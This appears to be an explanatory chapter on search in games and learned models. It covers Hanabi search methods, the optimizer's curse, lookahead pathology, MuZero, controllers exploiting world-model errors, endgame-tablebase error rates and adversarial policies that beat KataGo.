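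### Search among partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points, and can give only a limited number of hints. Three wrong plays lose all the points. Experienced players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, so a team depends on shared conventions.

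*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, a search method for such games. The players first agree on a policy, called the blueprint. On the searching player's turn, the program samples hands that player could be holding, given what has happened so far. It tries each legal action, then plays the game out with everyone following the blueprint. It deviates from the blueprint if another action has a higher average score.

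If only one player searches, that player needs to know the partners' policy, but the partners don't need to know about the search. They may draw a wrong conclusion from an unexpected action, but the simulated games include that mistake and the harm it does. If several players search separately, each wrongly assumes that the others are following the blueprint. Lerer and colleagues' multi-agent method avoids this by having all players run the same search, which they all know about. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) notes that the agents then know whether an action came from the blueprint or from search.

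Lerer and colleagues prove that these methods perform at least as well as the blueprint, up to a bounded error in the estimates. Search improved every agent they tested. The best scored 24.61 points, compared with a previous record of 24.08.

Search adds less when the blueprint is already strong. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a blueprint that scored 24.23 without search, 24.57 when one player used SPARTA and 24.61 with the multi-agent method. Jacob and colleagues started from a weaker policy trained on human games, which scored 19.72 when it always played its most likely action and 23.49 when one player used SPARTA. Single-player SPARTA thus added 3.8 points to the weaker policy and 0.3 to the stronger one, or about 71% and 44% of the gap to a perfect score.

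These figures rely on calculating the possible hands exactly, which doesn't work well with people. A person may make a move that the human-trained policy would never make, leaving the program with no hand that fits the game so far. Jacob and colleagues therefore trained a second network to guess the hidden cards, and added a penalty for departing from the human-trained policy. The table gives accuracy in predicting people's actions and the average score when one or both players searched.

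| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Score, one player searching | Score, both searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 10 | about 64% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| No search | 64% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

(The values of $\lambda$ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi's scores cover a wider range.)

Without a penalty, adding a second searching player lowers the score by almost 3 points, which removes nearly all the benefit of search. With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding a second searcher raises the score. Each player assumes that the other follows the human-trained policy, and the penalty keeps that assumption accurate enough. The penalty also keeps the game in situations that the card-guessing network has seen before, which may explain why the penalty helps a little even when only one player searches.

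Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 brings accuracy back to the level of the human-trained policy. When both players search, this change lowers the score by about 1.7 points out of 25, but the team still scores 2.3 points more than without search. Jacob and colleagues looked through the games and found that search mostly prevented serious mistakes, such as losing the third life, while keeping the human conventions for giving hints.

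These scores come from teams of programs, so they don't show how well the search would work with a human partner. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested that in two large experiments. Its method, piKL3, applies the human anchor to both search and training. It did better with people than the usual approach of training an agent to be the best partner for a policy that imitates humans. Its main limitation is needing many human games to learn the anchor.

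*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives a more recent comparison, using stand-ins for human players that learned from human games. In three-player Hanabi, a policy trained without a penalty for departing from human play scored only 6.93 points with these partners. Mismatched conventions explain only part of this low score, because the policy scored even less, 3.99, with copies of itself. In this case, human data seems to have helped the agent learn the game at all, as well as how people play it.

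## Searching with an imperfect evaluation or a learned model

A search that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen option is still worth 0.

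### How much a maximum overstates

The bias grows slowly with the number of options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the average of the highest of $n$ such estimates as

$$\left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4.$$

This comes to about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

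When all the options are equally good, the agent's choice doesn't matter, and only its forecast is wrong. Usually some options are better than others, so a high estimate reflects both merit and luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two. If true values have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $e$, a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's estimated lead over the average option is real. The table applies this formula to options whose true values average 0 with $s = 1$.

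| Options | Highest estimate, $e = 1$ | Its true value | Highest estimate, $e = 2$ | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

When the noise is as large as the real differences, the best-looking of 100 options is worth half of what it seems to be. It is still much better than an average option, and looking at more options keeps helping. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly argues that someone who only wants to pick a good treatment after an experiment can do well by taking the one with the highest estimate, even though that estimate is a poor forecast of the result.

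That changes when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one move is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly, while 100 other moves are worth 0 and their estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 100 estimates averages 2.5, and the chance that all of them fall below 1 is about 3 in 100 million, so the move with the highest estimate will almost always be a bad one. An agent that knew how noisy each estimate was could shrink the unreliable ones towards the average before comparing them.

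A search can also overestimate a move's value when it passes a maximum up a tree. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can go right and receive 0, or go left to a state with many actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has tried each of ten actions once, the best one looks worth about 1.4, so the agent goes left.

With two players, the opponent's replies bias the value downward, because the search takes a minimum over them. If evaluation errors are independent and all positions have the same true value, a quiet chess move that allows 30 replies looks about 2 standard deviations worse than it is. A check that allows only one reply has no such bias, so the search would prefer it even though it is no better. The effect is weaker in real chess, because positions one move apart share most of their evaluation errors.

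A prior only partly protects against evaluation errors. Suppose an agent plays its network's first choice unless another move looks better, and the alternative is really worse by one standard deviation of the evaluation noise. The alternative will still look better about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases its estimate is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The estimates that lead the agent to depart from its prior are therefore a biased sample, with larger errors than the estimates as a whole.

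### Rare large errors

Normally distributed noise almost never produces a very large error, but when large errors are more common, searching more widely can eliminate the true gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses a score that is the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has light tails, as normal noise does, optimizing the score under a KL penalty also raises the true value. If the error has heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while their true value is hardly better than the original policy's. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy can greatly raise its average score by giving slightly more probability to a few hugely overrated options.

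In an invented example where the gain disappears, true values again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are exact for 999 options in 1,000 and too high by a huge random amount for the other one.

| Options searched | Chance of meeting a hugely overrated option | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
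| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Searching 100 options works better than searching 1,000, and searching 10,000 is no better than choosing at random. The estimates are equally good in every row.

Value estimates in board games lie between −1 and 1, so their errors can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. But a network that occasionally evaluates a lost position as won causes a similar problem if the search examines enough positions. Scores in many video games aren't confined to such a narrow range.

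More data doesn't always help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a decision-maker who picks a setting between 0 and 1 using a model fitted to unlimited data from randomly chosen settings. The model has the wrong form. It is accurate over the data as a whole but badly wrong in one region, and the setting with the highest predicted outcome falls in that region, where the real outcome is zero. The error is systematic, so repeating the same measurements would not reveal it.

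### When deeper search plays worse

Minimax takes a maximum or minimum at every level of the tree, so errors could grow with depth. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and others found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves. These games assign a win or a loss to each final position independently of its neighbours. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work.

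A small example shows where the errors come from. Each position has two moves, and at every depth 62% of positions are wins for the player to move. This is the only proportion that stays the same from level to level. The evaluation is wrong 1% of the time at any depth.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Misjudging either one makes the lost position look won, so the chance of an error roughly doubles. In a won position, there is only one winning move about 76% of the time, and misjudging that move usually makes the position look lost. Going up two levels therefore multiplies the error rate by about $2 \times 0.76$, or 1.5. The search misjudges the root position about 1.5% of the time when it looks two turns ahead and about 7.5% of the time at ten turns.

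Nau later studied a model in which every move has a number, and the value of a final position depends on the sum of the numbers on the path to it. Final positions that are close together in the tree share most of their path, so their values are similar. In models of this kind, that similarity is enough to remove the pathology. Nearby positions in real games also have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after most sensible moves, so misjudging one of them doesn't make the position look lost. In the small version, a won position with two winning moves looks lost only if the evaluation misjudges both, which happens 1 time in 10,000.

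In 2010 Nau and colleagues compared the competing explanations. They found that the pathology was strongest when positions had many possible moves, neighbouring positions had little similarity, and the evaluation could take only a few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it could occur in some chess endgames and other sub-games, and in some variants of the sowing game Kalah.

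### The same problem in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more simulations. They built games in which every position is either won or lost. In a won position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses with probability $\gamma$, the *critical rate*. At $\gamma = 0$ no move from a won position loses, and at $\gamma = 1$ all but one do.

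Their search was UCT, an early form of MCTS with no policy network, which decides where to explore from visit counts alone. For each setting they generated 500 games and measured how often the search chose a winning move with budgets of 10 to 100,000 simulations. At $\gamma = 1$, more search eventually made the choices worse, whatever the exploration constant, the number of moves per position or the type of evaluation. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the effect almost disappeared.

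Averaging is part of the cause. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the search can get worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly. The table applies their formulas to a game with two moves per position and $\gamma = 1$. It shows the share of positions below each move that are won for the player who made that move.

| Turns after the move | Winning positions after the right move | Winning positions after the wrong move |
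|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 31% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 33.3% |

A search that spreads its simulations evenly uses most of them on the deepest positions, because those are the most numerous, so the averages for the two moves become almost identical. Minimax with the same perfect evaluations would find the right move at any depth.

The proof applies only with an extreme exploration constant, at least 330 for a search of 100 simulations. In the experiments, which used imperfect evaluations, the problem appeared at much lower constants. Minimax had the same problem with those evaluations, particularly when $\gamma$ was 0.7 or higher, so replacing averages with maxima and minima does not always solve it.

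These games are somewhat like chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for samples of about 20,000 chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches to approximate the positions' true values. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9. But chess positions late in the sample fell into two groups, with rates near 0 or near 1, while the artificial games kept one rate throughout. Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't show that MCTS gets worse with more search in any real game. The measured gains from longer searches in chess, Go and Hex suggest that it usually doesn't, at least for programs with good networks.

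### What averages and finished games can correct

AlphaZero's search avoids the problem in the table by spreading its simulations unevenly. As they concentrate on each player's best moves, the search's averages get closer to the minimax values.

Averaging also reduces independent errors, as Silver and colleagues argued about AlphaZero. If the errors in single evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 evaluations has an error of about 0.02.

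Averaging the evaluations of many positions can't remove an error that they all share. If the network misjudges a locked pawn structure or the safety of a large group of stones, it may make the same mistake at every position the search reaches. Opponents have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into such positions.

Finished games can correct shared errors, because the rules give their exact result. Suppose the network overrates every position below a move by 0.10. If a quarter of the visits end in finished games, the average is too high by only 0.075. In minimax, a single forced line to checkmate can determine the value exactly. This correction is strongest near the end of a game. Nguyen and Ramanujan made their games 50 turns deep so that the search would reach few finished positions.

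### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero can misjudge a position, but it is given the rules, so it can compute exactly which position a move leads to. An agent without the rules has to predict that too. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, which plans with a model it learns from its own play.

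The model has three parts. A *representation* network converts the current board or the most recent video frames into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. A *dynamics* network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A *prediction* network takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value estimate. The search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, except that it moves through hidden states rather than real positions.

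Training starts from a position in a stored game and applies the dynamics network to the next five actions the agent played. It adjusts all three networks so that their predictions at each step match the observed reward, the move probabilities from the search and the later outcome. The hidden state only has to support those three predictions, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen.

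MuZero's search checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the model having learned that illegal moves never occur. The search can also continue past the end of a game, and it uses the network's predicted value where AlphaZero would use the exact result. Without exact results, MuZero loses the main protection against errors shared across the network's predictions.

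Searching with a learned model did little harm in board games. With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave both programs up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as the searches used in training and enough for about 80,000 simulations at the training speed. MuZero kept getting stronger with more time and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

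Extra search helped much less in Atari. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per decision and set a record on a benchmark of 57 games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. Its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly in the longest searches. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's policy.

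In Ms. Pacman, search improved on the network's own choices throughout training, but by much less than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the model is less accurate in Atari. Another likely reason is that the network had already learned most of what a search could find.

Longer searches in a learned model are unlikely to find a reward that never appeared in its training games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to complete a long series of actions before it scores any points, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. MuZero trained only on its own games, so if it never reached a reward, its model had no example from which to predict one.

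The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with influencing later methods for learning from less data, learning from fixed datasets and planning in environments with random events.

### How much planning helps during training and play

Like AlphaZero, MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to produce the network's training targets and to choose actions at test time. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests MuZero with different combinations of these uses removed, on eight tasks: three Atari-style games, three simulated control tasks, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. The table gives median scores on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

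| Use of deeper search | Score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and choosing actions in training | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Using search for both jobs during training raised the score by about 44 points, and adding it at test time raised the score by about 10 more. In a separate comparison, test-time search added 7.4 points. It helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

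Training didn't need deep searches either. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training reached reasonable strength even in Go and Sokoban. Using too many simulations during training made the final network worse in many of the tasks.

The trained agents normally used between 10 and 150 simulations per decision. When Hamrick and colleagues increased this to 625 at test time, the median score across the tasks they tested, which did not include Go, fell 4.7 points below the normal level. They suggest that errors in the learned model accumulate over longer searches, and that the extra computation might be better used for more training on data the agent already has.

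Replacing the learned model with the real simulator helped less than this explanation might suggest. The score rose by only about 2 points in the median, although it more than doubled in Ms. Pacman. That gain may overstate the benefit, because the simulator contains information that isn't on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

### Value errors away from the usual moves

Hamrick and colleagues separated errors in the value estimate from errors in the model by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without using the prior and then picks the one with the highest value. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once, but an agent that did this and picked the action with the highest value played much worse than one that followed the network's policy.

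The collapse also happened with the real simulator, so errors in the model's predictions of what each action would do can't have caused it. The errors were in the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues infer that these errors are larger for actions that the policy rarely takes. The network learns values from states that the agent reached in training, and a rare action often leads to a state unlike any of those. The values of rare actions are therefore noisier, and an argmax can pick a bad action because of this noise even if most estimates are good.

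The prior therefore saves computation and also keeps the search among states where the value estimates are reliable. The Stratego results described earlier fit this explanation, since Ataraxos lost 485 Elo when Sokota and colleagues removed its anchor to the network.

Even with the prior, searching too long can lower scores. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and then tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, scores improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, which served as a perfect model, the decline began only at 3,125 simulations. Scores still fell because the value estimates and priors were imperfect.

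### A policy that won only inside its model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured how far an agent's score in a learned model can differ from its score in the real environment. Their agent learned a task from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

They recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next in a game. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary method that kept the settings that led to the longest survival. The controller didn't search at test time, but its training also optimized a predicted score, so, like search, it rewarded exploiting the model's mistakes.

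In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller moved into states unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong.

Raising the model's temperature setting makes its predictions more random. The table gives the average survival time of controllers trained at different temperatures.

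| Temperature | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got an almost perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a player that acts at random, which survives for 210 steps. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn from, and its high score didn't come entirely from exploiting the model.

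Adding randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, because a trick that depended on one exact prediction no longer worked reliably. The best temperature raised survival in the real environment more than fivefold. At a temperature of 1.30, the model became too difficult to learn in, and survival fell. The results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best setting, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

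### How far ahead a model can be trusted

A more accurate model reduces this problem but usually can't eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, a model will reverse at least one pair of policies unless it rates all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the real environment does. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

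The theorem counts even tiny reversals, most of which would do no harm. A second result limits the large ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model's and the real probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. (It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 if the model is completely wrong somewhere.) Then the model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

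$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with $\delta = 0.01$ is safe in this sense for 11 steps, and one with $\delta = 0.0001$ for 101 steps. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because $\delta$ depends on the model's worst error over all states and actions. A model that is completely wrong about one state and action but perfect everywhere else has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of 2 steps. Average accuracy on test data doesn't reveal such an error. But an agent that never goes near that state may be able to plan safely over a much longer horizon. The proof also covers only environments with a finite number of states, and it doesn't measure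 how often planners encounter large reversals.

### Keeping a planner away from the model's errors

One remedy is to make the planner avoid uncertain predictions. An agent can train several models on the same task and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It then subtracts a penalty from the value of any plan on which the models disagree.

In the earlier example with one reliable move and 100 noisy ones, suppose the agent subtracts 2 standard deviations from each noisy estimate. A noisy move now needs an estimate above 3 to beat the reliable move's 1, and the chance that at least one of the 100 gets there is about 13%. Without the penalty, the agent almost always chose a bad move. However, the penalty also makes the agent turn down good moves. A noisy move with a true value of 2 would now beat the reliable one only 16% of the time.

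The penalty works only if the agent can tell which predictions are uncertain. Models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes a bad plan look safe. Ha and Schmidhuber write that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but don't fully prevent an agent from exploiting its model's errors.

A stricter method, MOReL, treats an action with a very uncertain outcome as if it led to a dead end. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that MOReL has strong guarantees about how far its policy can fall short of the best one. Robust planning instead considers a range of possible models and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Both methods give up some possible reward for protection against errors.

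An agent can also keep its search close to the data it learned from. In MCTS, the prior does this by favoring familiar actions, and Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first test shows how much can depend on that prior. A shorter planning horizon does it by limiting how many steps ahead the agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites earlier work showing that an agent with little data should plan less far ahead, which agrees with the paper's own formula.

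These methods leave the model's errors in place. To correct them, an agent has to try its plans in the real environment and train on what happens. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating this cycle for harder tasks, because random play may never reach the states that matter. MuZero repeats it throughout training. If its search overrates a line of play, the agent tries that line, gets a worse result than it predicted and learns a lower value for it. This corrects the errors that searches of the training length tend to find. A much longer search at test time can reach states that no training game visited, and whether it helps or hurts play there depends on how well the networks generalize. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches 100 times as long as those in training, while in Atari it stopped improving at about twice the training length.

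## How close search comes to perfect play

There is no perfect player to compare programs with in the full game of chess, as there is on the small Hex boards that Jones used. But *endgame tablebases* record the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Judged against a tablebase, a move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

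Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They kept only positions where the choice of move affected the result, and they set up the search to work like AlphaZero's. They compared a strong network, rated 3062 in self-play, with a smaller one from very early in training, rated 1717. A longer account of the experiments, Haque (2021), adds a sample of about 830,000 positions with queen and rook against queen. The table shows mistakes per million positions. The four-piece columns combine six endgames totalling 20.6 million positions.

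| Simulations | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,930 | 2,306 | 18,573 |
| 400 | 8,333 | 35 | 857 |
| 800 | 5,605 | 12 | 516 |
| 1,600 | 3,877 | 4 | 278 |

With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made 89 mistakes in the four-piece endgames, or about one in 230,000 positions. In the three-piece endgames, it made none with 400 simulations or more. The weak network made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations than the strong one made with no search, so this much search didn't make up for less training and a smaller network.

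Search also helped the stronger network more. Going from 800 to 1,600 simulations removed 64% of the stronger network's remaining mistakes in four-piece positions, but only 31% of the weaker network's. In five-piece positions, it removed 46% of the stronger network's mistakes. Most chess positions have far more than five pieces, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well the networks play in the middle of a game.

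### Errors that survive the search

Without search, the strong network made mistakes most often in rare types of position, such as wins of an unusual length. A search of 400 simulations corrected all its mistakes in positions with short wins. The remaining mistakes were in positions where the win, or the loss to avoid, was many moves away.

Haque and colleagues traced several mistakes through the search. In one position, the network gave a drawing move a prior of 0.107 and the winning move 0.097, but valued the winning move at 0.35 and the drawing move at 0.01. The search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, the priors slightly favoured the winning pawn move, so the network played it without search. But the network valued this move at 0.11 and a drawing king move at 0.15, and searches of 400 to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. At about 2,200 simulations,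 the search reached positions where both sides had promoted a pawn to a queen, which the network evaluated as winning, and at 2,700 it switched to the pawn move.

Search can therefore correct a wrong prior quickly if the values are right, but if they are wrong, it may have to continue until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. This took longest in a five-piece position from Haque, where the search chose a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then preferred drawing moves until it had run 80,187. This is a real chess example of the pathology that Nguyen and Ramanujan produced in artificial games, although longer searches made fewer mistakes across the whole sample.

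With more pieces on the board, a low prior can also keep search from finding a win for a very long time. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a position where Leela missed a forced win after more than a million simulations, and notes that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. In a chess puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the forced mate, and 92.5% of those positions followed a single first move, partly because of the network's priors. Both puzzles are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

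Some of the mistakes are in positions that people find easy. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared the two engines' networks without search. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish spoiled only 0.26% of its winning positions, but in 87% of the positions it spoiled, White was attacking the pawn, which human players rarely fail to capture. The researchers had limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, so the test may understate its normal accuracy. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in the endgames tested when they searched 400 positions.

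### Connect Four and the source of value errors

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a 7×6 grid and try to line up four, is small enough for a program to solve any position exactly. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent* describes an agent trained on about 75,000 self-play games, with 600 simulations per move. The agent made few mistakes detectable by looking up to 14 moves ahead, but it still made mistakes in openings and long-term decisions.

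*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) found larger gaps after a shorter training run of 14,000 games. Its agent matched the solver's choice on 78.5% of moves and made at least one error in each of its 60 test games. This solver is stricter than the endgame tablebases because it also ranks moves by how quickly they win or how long they delay a loss. In the game the paper prints in full, the agent missed the solver's choice on 8 of 39 moves. Five of the misses changed the result, starting with the first move, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. The other three only made a win slower or a loss faster.

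The first player still won that game, because the second player made mistakes too. This happened in about 14% of the positions that were lost for the player to move. AlphaZero learns its value estimates from the results of its own games, so in these cases the network learned that a lost position was won. An agent's value estimates thus reflect the results of play between players like itself, which can differ from the results of perfect play.

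Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured how much search improves with more accurate values. They trained networks on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex without tree search. Their training target was the best estimated value one move ahead, whereas AlphaZero uses the game's final result. The resulting values were closer to the solver's than those of AlphaZero agents trained with up to 512 simulations per move. When they used these values in AlphaZero's search and kept its priors, the search made fewer errors, measured against the solver, at every budget they tested.

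A player that used the new values to look one move ahead averaged +0.38 in Hex and −0.09 in Connect Four against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It needed at most 49 network evaluations per move in Hex and 7 in Connect Four. In the larger games of 9×9 Go and Othello, the one-move player lost to an AlphaZero-style program with 200 simulations, but that program played better when it used the new values in its own search.

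### Winning, winning quickly and winning surely

AlphaZero's value estimate doesn't depend on how long the game takes, so an agent with perfect values would rate a mate in 2 and a mate in 40 equally. In Grill and colleagues' formula, moves with equal values share their probability in proportion to their priors. With perfect values, search would therefore shift probability away from losing moves, but the trained network's priors would still determine the choice among winning moves.

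In practice, a network rarely gives two winning moves exactly the same value. If it gives one 0.99 and the other 0.97, the agent will tend to play the first after a long search, even if the second wins much sooner. In Go, the agent would likewise give up 20 points of territory to raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%.

A perfect player can safely ignore how long a win takes, except that chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. For other players, a longer win means more chances to go wrong. An agent that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would spoil about 0.5% of wins that take 5 moves and 5% of those that take 50. An agent that ignores the length of a win could also delay it at every turn, because a winning position can usually still be won a move later. Haque and colleagues count all winning moves as correct, so their error rates don't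 measure how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule.

Developers can make search prefer faster wins. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's search score has an optional term that favours shorter wins, based on a prediction of how many moves are left. Another method multiplies the value by a discount, say 0.99, for every turn before the end. A certain win in 5 turns is then worth 0.95 and a certain win in 25 turns 0.78. But the discount can favour riskier moves. A move that wins in 3 turns with probability 0.85, and otherwise draws, is worth 0.82, so argmax would choose it over the certain win in 25 turns.

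### An opponent that looks for the errors

The endgame error rates are averages over all positions of a certain kind, but an opponent can steer the game towards positions that a program misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to do this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The new program, called the *adversary*, trained on games against KataGo, whose network was kept fixed. The training was similar to AlphaZero's, but the adversary learned only from its own moves. At KataGo's turns in the search tree, it sampled moves from KataGo's network instead of choosing them the way it chose its own. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so it first played an early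 version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate was high enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped these early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

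A second adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a different weakness. The table shows its win rate against the original KataGo when the adversary used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

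Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. With 10 million, it would need over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. By the Elo formula, 11 doublings of search cut the adversary's lead from about 620 points to 160. That is roughly 40 points per doubling, much less than the 128 or so between ordinary Hex agents. If the trend continued, KataGo would need some 160 million simulations per move to break even, though this is a rough guess because the last two rows are based on only 50 games each.

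The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then capturing the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group.

### Other programs, human players and defences

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an enormous head start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other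 players have since beaten several top programs in the same way, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

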